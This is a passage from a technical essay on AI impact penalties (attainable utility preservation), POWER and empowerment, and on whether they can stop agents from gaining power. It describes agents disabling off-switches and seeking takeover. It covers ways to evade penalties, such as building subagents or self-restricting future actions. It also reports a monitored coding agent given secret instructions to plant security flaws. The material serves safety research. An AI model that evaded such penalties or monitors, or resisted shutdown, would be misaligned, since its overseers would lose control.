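Comparing the agent's V* with its own prediction shows a gain only when the prediction was wrong. If the agent opened a cupboard on the first morning and found a second machine it didn't know about, its V* would jump from 38.7 to 43.0. This comparison would count the lucky find as a gain and a planned takeover as nothing, which is nearly the reverse of what a safeguard needs. To get round this, Shah considered replacing the agent's real beliefs with deliberately "dumber" ones, such as what it would expect after doing nothing or acting at random for a while. But this discards some of what the agent knows about the world, and he expected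 the results to depend a lot on the environment.

The factory owner in Turner's story used the starting position as his point of comparison. That works if he wants to know what is on the floor, but it doesn't show who put it there, so the delivered machines also count against the agent. He also has to fix the date of the starting position. If he reset it every month and allowed small increases, an agent that added one machine a month would look harmless.

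Comparing the agent's actions with inaction excludes the delivered machines, which would have arrived anyway, and counts only the ones the agent built. Most penalties on side effects therefore use some version of an inaction baseline, although their designers must then decide how long the inaction lasts and what the agent does afterwards. Shah's first argument relies on a similar comparison, and building a machine achieves more than not building it. His second argument compares the agent with its own forecast, and building a machine achieves no more than the agent forecast if the forecast already included that machine.

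An outsider's estimate comes closest to what Turner meant by intuitive power, but it depends on the outsider. One who had worked out the agent's plan would have put the first workshop at 38.7 on the first morning and would not have needed to revise that figure later. The agent will seem to gain more power to observers who understand less about what it can do.

So a claim that an agent has gained ability is incomplete without a stated comparison, and even that isn't always enough. V* can rank any two positions when the reward is known, but when it isn't, the limit Tarsney found on ranking options by power still applies.

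### Several agents

Shah suggested that anyone wanting a neat formal account might look at what power means in settings with several agents. The conservation argument requires an agent whose beliefs about the future are perfectly calibrated, so the agent has to be, in Shah's word, "larger" than its environment. An agent can't be larger than an environment that contains others like itself. To predict a rival exactly, it would have to work out everything the rival will think, including the rival's attempts to predict it. Agents of similar ability will therefore always surprise each other sometimes, so each can sometimes gain ability by its own lights.

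Surprises matter more here than the number of agents. Two perfect chess players would bring us back to the start of the argument, because the opening position already settles the result and neither player can improve on it. Between ordinary players, a blunder can turn a lost position into a won one. The player who benefits has then gained by any of these comparisons, including the one with her own forecast, unless she expected the blunder.

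## Penalising an agent for raising its own attainable reward

Turner's formal version of "optimize the objective, without becoming more able to optimize the objective" compares each action with inaction. It belongs to a family of penalties he calls attainable utility preservation (AUP). An AUP agent receives its task reward minus a penalty for changing what it could achieve, and a number called lambda sets the penalty's weight. Turner's earlier versions measured this change with auxiliary rewards, meaning goals other than the agent's task. In 2020, he proposed measuring it with the task reward itself, with a view to agents far more capable than people.

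### Four repairs

He started from an equation with one auxiliary reward. If A(s,a) is the agent's action value for that reward, and "wait" is the action of doing nothing, the agent receives

R(s,a) − lambda × |A(s,a) − A(s,wait)| / A(s,wait)

Because of the absolute value, rises and falls count equally. The division turns the change into a fraction of what the agent could get after waiting a turn.

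Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is switched on. Turner thought this a good stand-in for power, because resources and control over the off-switch both help an agent survive. But he saw that a very clever agent might get round the penalty by building a machine that watches its behaviour and, if the agent ever starts pursuing survival for its own sake, cuts its chances of survival back to their original level. The agent's measured ability to survive would stay flat while it became much more able to do its task.

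Turner's answer was to use R in the penalty as well. He reasoned that the agent seeks power in order to get more R, so if the penalty measures the agent's ability to get R, no trick can increase that ability without also increasing the measure.

Q* includes immediate reward, so the penalty now applied to every clip the agent made, when Turner wanted it to apply only to gains in power. He therefore dropped immediate reward from the penalty and compared only the expected V* of the states that acting and waiting lead to. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if taking the largest immediate reward is safe, because the agent is no longer penalised for anything it gains within a single step.

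Turner then changed the divisor. Dividing by the value of waiting makes the penalty shrink as the agent grows more powerful, and he wanted it to stay strong. He guessed that an agent could go from 50 to 90 percent of the attainable reward by being more useful and taking basic security precautions, but that going from 90 to 99 percent would probably mean taking power away from people. The penalty also missed some cases because of timing. If the designers are going to shut the agent down in five minutes, it can wait one step and still have time to stop them, so stopping them now hardly changes its prospects and incurs almost no penalty. Turner's new divisor was V*(s) − Q*(s,wait), which is what the agent loses by wasting one turn. When a single turn matters little, this divisor is small too, which keeps the penalty from becoming negligible.

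Finally, he counted only increases. Cautious plans often lower V*, as does using up a reward that is available only once, and he saw no reason to discourage either. The finished penalty is

lambda × max(expected V* after acting − expected V* after waiting, 0) / (V*(s) − Q*(s,wait))

where max(…, 0) replaces any negative number with zero. If waiting is already the best action, the divisor is zero, and Turner simply has the agent wait.

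### The finished penalty in the workshop

When the workshop has one machine, making clips and waiting both leave it with one, so making clips incurs no penalty. Building another machine leads to a V* of 43.0 and waiting leads to one of 38.7, a difference of 4.30. Dividing this by 3.87, the value the agent loses by wasting a day, gives a penalty for building of 1.11 lambda. The penalty appears to work, because the agent is penalised for adding a machine but not for using the one it has.

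In the steel workshop, fetching leads to a V* of 5.26 and waiting to one of 4.74. The difference is 0.526 and a wasted day costs 0.474, so the penalty for fetching steel is also 1.11 lambda. The two actions cost the same at every stage of Turner's repairs, as these penalties show (all in multiples of lambda):

| Action | R replaces the auxiliary reward | Immediate reward dropped | Divisor changed | Only increases count |
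|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make clips, one machine | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build, one machine | 0.11 | 0.12 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Fetch steel | 0.11 | 0.12 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Bend steel | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0 |

Turner's repairs work as designed. Dropping immediate reward removes the penalty for making clips, and counting only increases in attainable reward removes the penalty for bending steel. But none of the repairs distinguishes the machine from the steel.

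The equation for Q* explains why. Let r be the extra immediate reward that an action brings compared with waiting, and let D be the extra expected V* of the state it leads to. If the action is the best one available, its Q* equals V*(s), so

V*(s) − Q*(s,wait) = r + gamma × D

and, as long as D isn't negative, the penalty is

lambda × D / (r + gamma × D)

When r is zero, D cancels and the penalty is lambda/gamma. So the penalty is the same for any best action that brings no more immediate reward than waiting, whether the action leads to one bent clip or to control of the planet. With gamma at 0.9, it is about 1.11 lambda.

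The formula also covers actions that bring some reward now and some later. The sum r + gamma × D is the action's total advantage over waiting, and gamma × D is the part that arrives later. For a best action that loses no immediate reward, the penalty is lambda/gamma times the share of its advantage that arrives later. Shah had objected that only immediate reward separated "optimize" from "become more able to optimize", and Turner's final equation measures that difference.

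Because the penalty depends on when reward arrives, it can change when a designer rewrites the reward. Under the shaped reward with potential 10k, which rewards the agent immediately for building, going from one machine to two lowers V* from 28.7 to 23.0, so building incurs no penalty. If the customer instead pays for each clip a day late, with interest, an agent with nine machines is penalised 1.11 lambda every day that it makes clips. Without a penalty, the agent would behave identically under the original reward and both rewrites.

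### The off-switch level

Turner tested the equation in a gridworld, a small grid of squares on which a simulated agent moves. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. Unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, the episode ends before it can reach the goal. A safe agent would leave the switch alone and accept being shut down.

With the original auxiliary-reward equation, the agent disables the switch and completes the level when lambda is 1 or less, but with the final equation it does so only when lambda is 0.125 or less. Turner attributed the change to which steps are penalised. Reaching the goal ends the level, which removes the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary reward. The original equation therefore penalised finishing by about lambda, and the agent still gained overall as long as that penalty was below 1. The final equation doesn't penalise finishing, but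 it penalises the agent for following the best plan on the way to the goal.

The improvement is real, but the equation penalises disabling the off-switch the same amount as an ordinary step towards the goal. Both are best actions with no immediate reward, so both incur a penalty of lambda/gamma. When lambda is 0.125, roughly eight such steps would be enough to cancel a reward of 1. An agent with the same distance to cover and no switch in its way would stop pursuing the goal at about the same lambda.

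### Choosing lambda

Turner planned to start with a large lambda and lower it until the agent did something reasonably helpful. He had argued that this would avoid catastrophe if the penalty for the worst plans were, say, at least ten times the penalty for the most impactful plan the designers would accept. In the two workshops, the penalty for building a machine is exactly the same as the penalty for fetching steel.

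With k machines, building one more adds 9 − k to the value of making clips forever, so the penalized agent keeps building as long as 9 − k is greater than 1.11 lambda. When lambda is 5, it stops at four machines, and when lambda is above 7.2, it never builds and makes one clip a day. A trip for steel incurs a penalty of 1.11 lambda today and yields a clip tomorrow, which is worth 0.9 today, so the agent doesn't fetch steel when lambda is above 0.81.

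In the steel workshop, the agent makes a clip only once the designer lowers lambda to just below 0.81. With the same setting in the workshop with machines, the agent builds all eight. With lambda at 0.85, it would still build all eight machines but wouldn't fetch a piece of steel. Each step of preparation incurs the same penalty however much it leads to, so large projects are more likely than small ones to be worthwhile despite the penalty.

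Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, raise the same worry about similar penalties. Lowering lambda gradually is safe only if the agent passes through a range where it is both useful and harmless. They warn that this range may be hard to find or unstable, and that designers may not notice when they have left it, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that the designers don't.

### Whether size could separate them

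Without the division, the penalties for building a machine and fetching a piece of steel are no longer equal. The penalty is 4.30 lambda for building and 0.53 lambda for fetching steel, about an eighth as much. Perhaps a designer could set lambda so that the agent still fetches steel but doesn't build the machine.

This partly works. With lambda at 1.6, the penalty for fetching is 0.84 and the reward is 0.9, so the agent keeps the steel workshop running. In the other workshop, it builds one machine and stops at two instead of nine, because a third would add 7 to the value of its plan but incur a penalty of 7.7. This is close to the narrow improvement that Turner expected of his paperclip agent.

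But the size of the penalty depends on the reward for each clip as much as on the kind of action the agent takes. If each bent clip earned a reward of 10 instead of 1, the penalty for fetching one piece of steel would be 5.26 lambda, more than the penalty for the machine. Small penalties also add up. After nine trips for steel, the agent's total penalty, before discounting, is larger than the penalty for a second machine would have been, yet the workshop is no better equipped than on the first day.

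A cutoff on individual penalties can't separate using an ability from gaining more of it either, because an agent could assemble a machine in a hundred small stages, each raising V* only slightly. (Under the rescaled penalty, splitting up the work increases the total penalty, because each stage adds about lambda. An errand of ten short walks would then be penalised far more than building a machine in one day.) A limit based on size can at best cap the agent's overall gain, and whoever sets it has to know how much reward the ordinary work brings in.

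### Two derivations by Shah

Shah worked out what Turner's final equation does over a whole run. He assumed a world without chance, a reward that depends only on the current state, and some action that is always better than waiting. Under these assumptions, the agent's current action can't change its current reward, so r is always zero and every step of the best plan incurs a penalty of lambda/gamma. Over an infinite future, these penalties add up to minus infinity. He concluded that the agent could never settle into the best plan permanently, whatever its task. This seemed odd to him, since the answer ought to depend on whether the plan gains power.

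The sum is infinite because Shah's formula discounts the rewards but not the penalties. With the same discount on both, a penalty of 1.11 lambda at every step adds up to 11.1 lambda, which an agent with enough reward at stake would accept. The agent would still receive a flat penalty at every step, and Shah's objection that this penalty has nothing to do with power would still apply. The result also depends on his assumption about rewards. In the workshop with machines, reward depends on the action, so once the agent has nine machines it can make clips forever without any penalty, whereas in the steel workshop it is penalised every other day.

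Shah suspected that the odd divisor was to blame, so he tried the penalty with a constant in its place. He kept the assumptions of no chance and a state-based reward, and added that waiting leaves the world exactly as it was. This rules out deliveries, other people and even the weather. He also assumed that the agent never does anything worse than waiting. Its penalized reward for moving from s to s' is then

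R(s) − lambda × (V*(s') − V*(s))

Along a run, each state after the first appears twice. Its V* is subtracted when the agent arrives and added back when the agent leaves, by which time it has lost one more factor of gamma. Apart from a constant that depends on the starting state, the remainder is a penalty on each later state of

lambda × (1 − gamma)/gamma × V*(s)

So the agent is penalised for being in good states, in proportion to their value for its own task. With gamma at 0.9, this comes to 4.30 lambda for each day with one machine and 10 lambda for each day with nine. (The workshop's reward depends on the action, but the result is the same because V* never falls there.) If Turner's penalty had multiplied V*(s') by gamma, it would have been a shaping reward, and by the theorem of Ng and colleagues it would not have changed the agent's best plan.

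Shah compared the result to satisficing, in which an agent settles for any plan that is good enough, and to quantilization, in which it picks at random from the best few percent of plans. He thought both were simpler than Turner's equation and would rather have used one of them. He also thought the penalty no longer measured power.

That last judgement seems slightly harsh. V* is a reasonable measure of how well placed an agent is, so penalising states with high V* partly penalises ability. But V* is also high when the agent is about to finish an ordinary job. Putting steel on the bench raises V* just as adding a new machine does, and the penalty treats both as gains in ability.

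### Krakovna's objections

Krakovna disagreed with using the agent's own reward, R, in the penalty. She wrote that an agent's reward is usually not what people want, and that if it were, nobody would need a penalty. Auxiliary rewards drawn at random have a decent chance of covering outcomes that people care about. She also pointed out that an auxiliary penalty that counts losses of ability can discourage the agent from breaking things, whereas a penalty on gains in the agent's own attainable reward can't prevent side effects even in principle.

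Turner replied that the penalty was meant to stop the agent from gaining power, which he conjectured would remove the main incentive to harm people. He agreed that it would be wildly inappropriate for preventing ordinary side effects such as broken vases. But he thought a sufficiently intelligent agent would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it, so the problem to solve was the agent trying to take that power.

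Shah explained that this reply assumes a connection between people's ability to pursue their own goals, which they want to keep, and the agent's ability to pursue a different goal, which the penalty limits. Both would have to depend on how much power the agent has. If the agent's power stayed low, everyone else could pursue their goals about as well as they could without the agent. Shah didn't believe the penalty would keep the agent's power low unless the penalty was strong enough to make the agent do nothing.

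In the example of the laboratory that designs new viruses, reading biology textbooks makes the agent better at designing viruses, so the penalty discourages it from reading them. The penalty doesn't apply to letting a virus escape and kill everyone, because that doesn't help the agent design more viruses. Krakovna thought the penalty should clearly apply to the escape instead of the reading.

Krakovna also expected trouble because the equation sets the task directly against the penalty. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), most research on side effects uses the inaction baseline as a reference point for measuring impact and constraining behaviour, not as a standard of performance. Turner's equation measures impact in the same units as performance. Krakovna predicted that such an agent would either do nothing or simply maximize R, depending on lambda.

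To find out, she proposed a test with three possible behaviours:

- put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world;
- put a strawberry on a plate while taking over the world;
- do nothing.

A good penalty should produce the modest behaviour at some setting of lambda, instead of switching the agent straight from taking over the world to doing nothing. The strawberry comes from a puzzle by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Naiff and Goel use to explain low-impact agents. In his version, an AI must place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else.

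The workshops give different results on a small version of this test. In the workshop where machines are available, the agent passes when lambda is above 7.2, because it makes one clip a day and leaves the workshop as it is. The steel workshop fits Krakovna's prediction. When lambda is below 0.81, the agent works exactly as it would with no penalty, and when lambda is above 0.81, it does nothing. The agent passes where the modest job is rewarded immediately. Putting a strawberry on a plate takes many unrewarded steps, so it is more like the steel job.

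Krakovna noted that the equation had been tested only on the off-switch level, which she considered far from enough. Turner conceded that it hadn't been thoroughly validated and that she, Shah and others had made good arguments against his "preliminary equations", but he still thought there might be a better way to capture the idea. He wasn't convinced that returning to random rewards would solve the problem, because an agent could build a device to hold its auxiliary abilities constant while it gained power. He thought penalties based on the agent's own reward at least closed some loopholes of that kind.

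### Getting a helper to do it

Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on low-impact agents, found a loophole that none of the four repairs closed. The penalty compares the agent's behaviour with waiting, so waiting itself is never penalised. If the agent can build a helper, called a subagent, it can then wait forever while the subagent pursues R for it.

The agent still has to build the helper without being penalised, and Armstrong described a way to do it. Suppose the work takes ten turns and is close to the best way of pursuing R. The agent programs the helper so that, if it is finished on time, it first holds the agent still for one turn and only then starts on R. If it is finished a turn late, it starts immediately. At every point during construction, continuing to build and taking a turn off lead to the same expected reward. The agent's V* never rises above what waiting would give, so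 the agent avoids the penalty and loses only one turn. Turner credited a commenter named Ofer with pointing out the problem first.

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) works through many variations, mostly with an auxiliary reward. In his gridworld, a robot wants to press a blue button, and the penalty depends on how easily it could press a red one. The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so a heavily penalised robot takes a long detour. But it can also build a helper from nearby parts and send it down the corridor. The helper can pass right beside the red button without penalty, because the penalty counts only what the original robot could do.

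This works only if the robot gives up some control. If it could shout "go south" and the helper would obey, pressing the red button would still be within the robot's own ability. Counting the helper's abilities as well would require a way to recognize helpers, and Armstrong doubts that anyone has one. A boulder rolling down the corridor could serve the same purpose as the helper, even though a boulder makes no decisions.

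He then shows that the helper isn't essential. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so an agent can escape it by restricting its own later actions. A robot that makes itself unable to turn while walking can go straight past the red button without penalty, because at no point could it press the button. The penalty then restricts only what the agent does, not what it is able to do. This is nearly the reverse of what Turner wanted, since the agent still gets its powerful helper and only some uses of it remain forbidden.

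According to Naiff and Goel's summary of Armstrong's results, an incentive not to lose ability still works when the agent creates a helper, but an incentive not to gain ability can fail. Turner's final equation penalises only gains, so a helper can defeat it. Naiff and Goel add that an agent might not need to build a helper if it could persuade a person to act for it.

Turner basically agreed that AUP fails if an agent can place arbitrary restrictions on its own future actions, and he wondered whether some design could remove the incentive to do so. He didn't think the loophole was fatal, writing that other problems people had said doomed AUP had each turned out to be a fixable design choice. But this one had survived all his repairs, which he took as some evidence that it was harder. He had also thought that the choice of inaction action hardly mattered, and that even a random action would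 do unless it systematically helped the agent get more reward. Armstrong's helper gets around that condition too, because it makes an idle turn as valuable as a working one.

### What became of the own-reward equations

The off-switch level appears to be the only experiment on Turner's own-reward version. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli ran a much larger AUP experiment in worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, but they had the agent preserve its ability to pursue one randomly generated reward rather than its own reward. Krakovna warned that results from random rewards were unlikely to carry over to the own-reward version. Turner's 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, also describes AUP as a way of preserving an agent's ability to pursue auxiliary rewards.

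Other researchers have kept parts of AUP without the own-reward penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with waiting, as Turner did, but penalises only harmful effects. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five separate scores, including one for the task and an AUP-based one for low impact, and ranks them in strict order of priority. Keeping the scores separate stops the task and the penalty from competing directly, which was Krakovna's concern.

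Turner himself moved away from the equations. A commenter asked him how such an agent could do anything impressive. If its goal is to make a paperclip and its only possible next step is to move its arm towards some wire, the penalty might lead it to do nothing. A designer could reward the arm movement, but only if she already knew that it was useful. Since she couldn't reward the steps towards a machine that nobody had thought of, the agent would do roughly what a person in its place would do.

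Turner answered that a planner can accept several unrewarded steps for a reward at the end, but he agreed that those steps might be heavily penalised. He wrote that the final equation "penalizes the agent for moving towards its objective", and this was one reason he was dissatisfied with it.

In 2021 he told AXRP that he was leaning towards thinking there was no clean solution. By then he also had a worry that would apply even to a perfect formula. A company that could set how much impact its AI was allowed to have would be under competitive pressure to raise the limit a little, and with many companies making that decision, he expected one to go too far. He had also come to think that penalizing gains in an agent's average ability across many goals gave it more sensible incentives than penalizing gains in its ability to pursue its own goal.

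## Measuring ability across many goals

Turner came to prefer measuring an agent's average ability across many goals. This measure grew out of a contrast he drew in 2018 in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. He wrote that, compared with doing nothing, some actions narrow the range of outcomes an agent could still bring about, because materials used for one goal are no longer available for others. Steel made into paperclips, for example, can't be used for a bridge. Other actions widen that range by putting the agent in a better position to achieve almost any goal, such as gaining money that could pay for either paperclips or a bridge.

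Measuring an agent's ability across many goals looks like a promising way to tell using an ability from gaining more of it. Using an ability tends to use something up, which leaves the agent able to do less, while gaining one lets it do more. Because the test also counts goals the agent isn't pursuing, it should distinguish a machine that is useful for every goal from a step that only helps make the next paperclip. In a similar example from Turner, tuning an algorithm for the job at hand changes an agent's ability to reach most goals far less than inventing a powerful, general method of optimization does.

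### POWER

Turner and colleagues later turned the idea into a number, which they call POWER. For a state s it is

POWER(s) = (1 − gamma)/gamma × average of (V*(s) − R(s))

The average covers many reward functions, each weighted by its probability. V* is the value the agent would get by pursuing each reward as well as possible, but Turner and colleagues also define a version for agents that can't find the best plan.

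In this model, reward depends only on the state, so R(s) is the reward for the agent's current state. The agent can't change that reward, so the definition subtracts it to make POWER reflect only control over the future. The factor in front turns the remaining total into an average reward per step, which stays finite no matter how patient the agent is.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one neighboring state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

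For Turner and colleagues, one action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. The other action is the comparison that was missing when Turner asked "gaining power compared to what?"

### Three goals in the workshop

For example, a workshop has one machine and ten pieces of steel, with no more steel coming. Each day the machine can turn one piece into a clip, a hook or a spring. Three equally likely goals give a reward of 1 for each clip, each hook or each spring, respectively, and gamma is 0.9. The model bases reward on the state, so the state records what the workshop made the day before. Subtracting R(s) therefore leaves out items the workshop has already made, and POWER is a tenth of the average value of what it can still make.

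Ten pieces of steel are worth 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹ = 6.51 for any of the three goals. The agent can take one of the actions in the table, today only. The figures show what it could still achieve from tomorrow morning.

| Today's action | Clips | Hooks | Springs | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6.51 | 6.51 | 6.51 | 0.651 |
| Add a second machine that makes anything | 8.19 | 8.19 | 8.19 | 0.819 |
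| Add a jig that doubles the speed of making clips | 8.19 | 6.51 | 6.51 | 0.707 |
| Make a clip | 6.13 | 6.13 | 6.13 | 0.613 |
| Fetch ten more pieces of steel | 8.78 | 8.78 | 8.78 | 0.878 |
| Refit the machine to make clips twice as fast and nothing else | 8.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.273 |

The first four rows agree with ordinary judgement. The second machine raises POWER by about a quarter, and making a clip lowers it. The jig raises POWER a third as much as the machine does, and would raise it only a hundredth as much if there were a hundred products instead of three. An agent that wants only clips can attain a reward of 8.19 with either the jig or the machine, so a penalty on its own attainable reward would be the same for both.

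The steel is a problem because most people would call fetching ten pieces stocking up for the job, yet it raises POWER more than adding a machine does. The gain disappears as the agent uses the steel, as it did with the single piece in the earlier workshop, but a penalty applied at each step would still fall on the delivery.

The refit is worse because it makes the agent better at its own task yet cuts POWER by more than half. POWER would still fall if the one remaining product were a nerve gas, even though the workshop would have become far more dangerous. The model leaves out the people whom the agent could threaten with such a weapon. Being able to threaten people helps with most goals, so POWER would presumably rise if the model included them.

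### What the theorem requires

The main theorem that Turner and colleagues prove is about where agents end up. It covers a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and an agent that maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited future. What matters to such an agent is which long-run patterns it can settle into, where a pattern is the share of time it spends in each state. Take two sets of these patterns. The theorem has two conditions:

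- swapping the labels on some pairs of states turns every pattern in the smaller set into one in the larger set;
- the patterns in the two sets share no states with any other pattern that could be the single best one for some reward function.

Then, for most reward functions, ending up in the larger set is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in the smaller one. Here, "most" means that if you take any reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

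Being switched off is a single pattern, in which the agent stays off forever. If there are at least two other states where the agent could stay forever, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour ending up somewhere other than off.

Turner and colleagues show that the definition of POWER doesn't by itself imply that optimal agents seek it. In one small environment, the first of two actions leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the second to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. This can happen because POWER is a mean, so large gains on a few goals can raise it.

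POWER also has trouble detecting expansion by a patient agent like the one in the theorem. Suppose the workshop with free materials can hold at most nine machines, which can make any of the three products. With one machine, the agent's POWER is 3.87 when gamma is 0.9, 8.30 when gamma is 0.99, and 8.93 when gamma is 0.999. Building the other eight machines raises it to 9 in each case. A patient agent with one machine already has nearly all the POWER of an agent with nine, because it can build the rest and discounts later rewards only slightly. In the limit as gamma approaches 1, no action can raise POWER in a deterministic environment, because any pattern the agent can settle into after the action was already available before it.

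This is the "always had" argument applied to every goal at once. Turner and colleagues prove a related result about reversible moves. If an agent can go from one state to another and back in one certain step each way, the two states' POWER differs by at most (1 − gamma) times the spread of possible rewards. So fetching one piece of steel or using it up barely changes a patient agent's POWER, as a designer would want, but unfortunately building a machine barely changes it either.

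### Experiments with auxiliary goals

The AUP penalty with auxiliary goals came before POWER. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) applied it to many auxiliary goals at once, adding up the sizes of the changes in the agent's ability to achieve each goal, so that gains and losses both increase the penalty.

Adding up the changes in the table without their signs makes a big difference to the refit, which scores 14.7. The steel scores 6.8, the second machine 5.0, the jig 1.7 and making a clip 1.2. The penalty therefore applies to the specialised workshop, which POWER misses, but it also applies to the ordinary use of steel.

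They tested the method in five gridworlds. In three, the agent had to reach a goal square without pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person, or disabling its off-switch. In the fourth, it had to save a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back on the belt. In the fifth, it had to leave a pallet alone as it moved toward a person. The auxiliary goals, usually thirty, were random, and none described the side effect to avoid.

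An agent that looked nine steps ahead and used the full penalty got the best result in all five tests. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent failed the first three. Five random goals were enough, which Turner and colleagues took as support for the idea that an agent able to reach one goal tends to be able to reach others.

Another version of the agent, penalised only for losses of ability, disabled the off-switch because staying on doesn't reduce what an agent can achieve. This is the experiments' main evidence that a safeguard has to count gains in ability as well as losses.

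These were tiny worlds, though, and the planning agents had perfect models of them. Staying switched on was the only real gain in ability available. No agent had to choose between fetching materials and building a better tool, so the experiments don't show whether the penalty can separate using an ability from gaining more of it.

Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the method to language models in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They list three limits of the original: it requires the optimal action values for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose lambda, and offers no guarantee about how often things go wrong. They keep the form of the penalty but replace the action values with scores from overseers, which can be smaller models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default. Lambda rises after a bad outcome and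 falls after a good one, which holds the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a target.

In the main experiment, a coding agent tried to fix 300 software bugs. About half the time, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in its most thorough patch. The system called a weaker model ten times to score each patch. With a target of 5 percent, it chose a flawed patch 5.0 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent without oversight. It solved 14.3 percent of the bugs. Always choosing the most cautious patch would have solved 12 percent, and always choosing the most thorough one 29 percent, so the method lost most of the benefit of the better patches. In a text-based game, by contrast, a looser target cut ethical violations without reducing the agent's reward.

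This method handles the problem of choosing lambda well, but it no longer measures ability. An overseer's score can reflect anything the overseer finds suspicious, and the overseer has to judge whether a patch would make the agent more capable later. The method also learns from mistakes, which is a problem when a single mistake could let the agent seize control. Overman and Bayati warn that it isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes.

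### Empowerment

Another measure, empowerment, doesn't use goals. It is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the state of the world a given number of steps later. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the two simplest cases. Empowerment is zero bits if the agent's actions change nothing, and log₂ N bits if the agent can reliably bring about any one of N distinguishable states.

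In a single day, the workshop with one machine can produce a clip, a hook, a spring or nothing new, which makes four possible results, or 2 bits. The jig also makes two clips possible, for a total of five results, or 2.3 bits. A second machine allows ten combinations, or 3.3 bits. Ten more pieces of steel add nothing, because a day's work uses only one. So far, this measure is closer to ordinary judgement than POWER was.

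But suppose the agent buys a rack of paints and can finish each clip in any of a hundred colours. There are then 103 possible results, or 6.7 bits, twice as many as with the second machine. The steel adds nothing only because the horizon is one day, and over a month it would add a good deal.

Turner and colleagues object to this arbitrary choice of horizon. In one of their examples, an agent's empowerment alternates between two values depending on whether the horizon is even or odd. In another, two positions have equal empowerment although one gives the agent more control over the path it takes. They suggest measuring control over whole paths instead of end points, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines empowerment roughly this way, for someone who can react to events along the path. This definition deals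 with the second example, but the paints would still count for more than the machine.

Work with language models shows the same gap between options and ability. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) found that high empowerment did not predict success on shopping tasks, where the hard part was reasoning rather than reaching the right pages. High empowerment also did not predict success when a model had plenty of control over pages that were irrelevant to its task.

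According to *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025), an agent can increase its empowerment either by going to a state with more of it or by changing itself or its environment. Fetching steel and building a machine both change the environment, so this division doesn't separate them in the workshop example, although it sounds like the distinction Turner wanted between moving around and real improvement. Learning is even harder to classify. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent could have in principle from the control it believes it has, and shows that the second grows as the agent explores. An agent can therefore gain ability, in one sense, without anything in the workshop changing.

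Some agents would treat empowerment as a goal in itself. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that such an agent would seek power directly, not only as a means to later reward. Because gaining ability is this agent's task, an instruction to do the task without gaining ability would leave it with nothing to do.

An agent can also gain ability as a by-product of pursuing another goal. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a robot whose goal is to give a person more power. It opens a series of boxes full of switches that each control part of the world. It hands over the switches that the person can read and keeps the others, because handing them over would only delay opening the next box. The robot ends up with more power than the person but never uses the switches it keeps, since it doesn't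 know what the person would want done with them. This is a small version of Turner's idle conglomerate in which a sensible planner would in fact leave the power unused.

### Choosing the goals

Empowerment counts a hundred colours of clip as a hundred options. POWER can do better only if whoever chooses the goals declines to count them that way. Suppose the hundred colours become a hundred separate goals, alongside hooks and springs. The clip jig now helps with 100 goals out of 102, and it raises POWER to 0.816, almost the same as the general-purpose machine's 0.819. Nothing in the workshop has changed except the list. (Market prices also weigh different goods against one another, but they get their weights from buyers.)

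Turner has answered a version of this complaint, that a modeller could make any outcome seem to leave many options open by splitting it into a million states. He replied that how a system encodes its observations and actions determines which states exist, so a claim about a million states is either true or false. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much weight each goal should get, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to this. For example, if the only goal is to be switched off, then being switched off has the most POWER. Their theorems avoid choosing weights by counting relabelled versions of each reward function.

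Thorstad challenges that counting argument with an example he calls Dreamland. In it, the off state is replaced by a huge network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can move anywhere except out. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so by the theorem's reasoning most reward functions would favour going in. Either designers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that counting sheep in a thousand rooms is much like being off. Thorstad is somewhat sympathetic to the second answer, but points out that it gives up the counting argument.

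He adds that we can learn little about a particular agent from the number of relabellings that favour some behaviour. For example, most ways of shuffling his own values would have him robbing old ladies, but that doesn't mean he ever came close to doing so.

That second objection is about predicting what agents will do, and a penalty can work without such predictions. Dreamland is more of a problem for POWER as a measure of ability, because an agent locked inside could score very highly while being unable to affect anything outside. To fix this, one could average only over goals that concern the outside world, or that people care about. But then someone has to specify those goals, and one attraction of measuring ability was that designers wouldn't have to write down human values.

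Tarsney shows that no clever choice of formula removes the need for weights. His proof compares two positions, which with four possible outcomes look like this:

- in the first, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, and the other three then have a 1/3 chance each;
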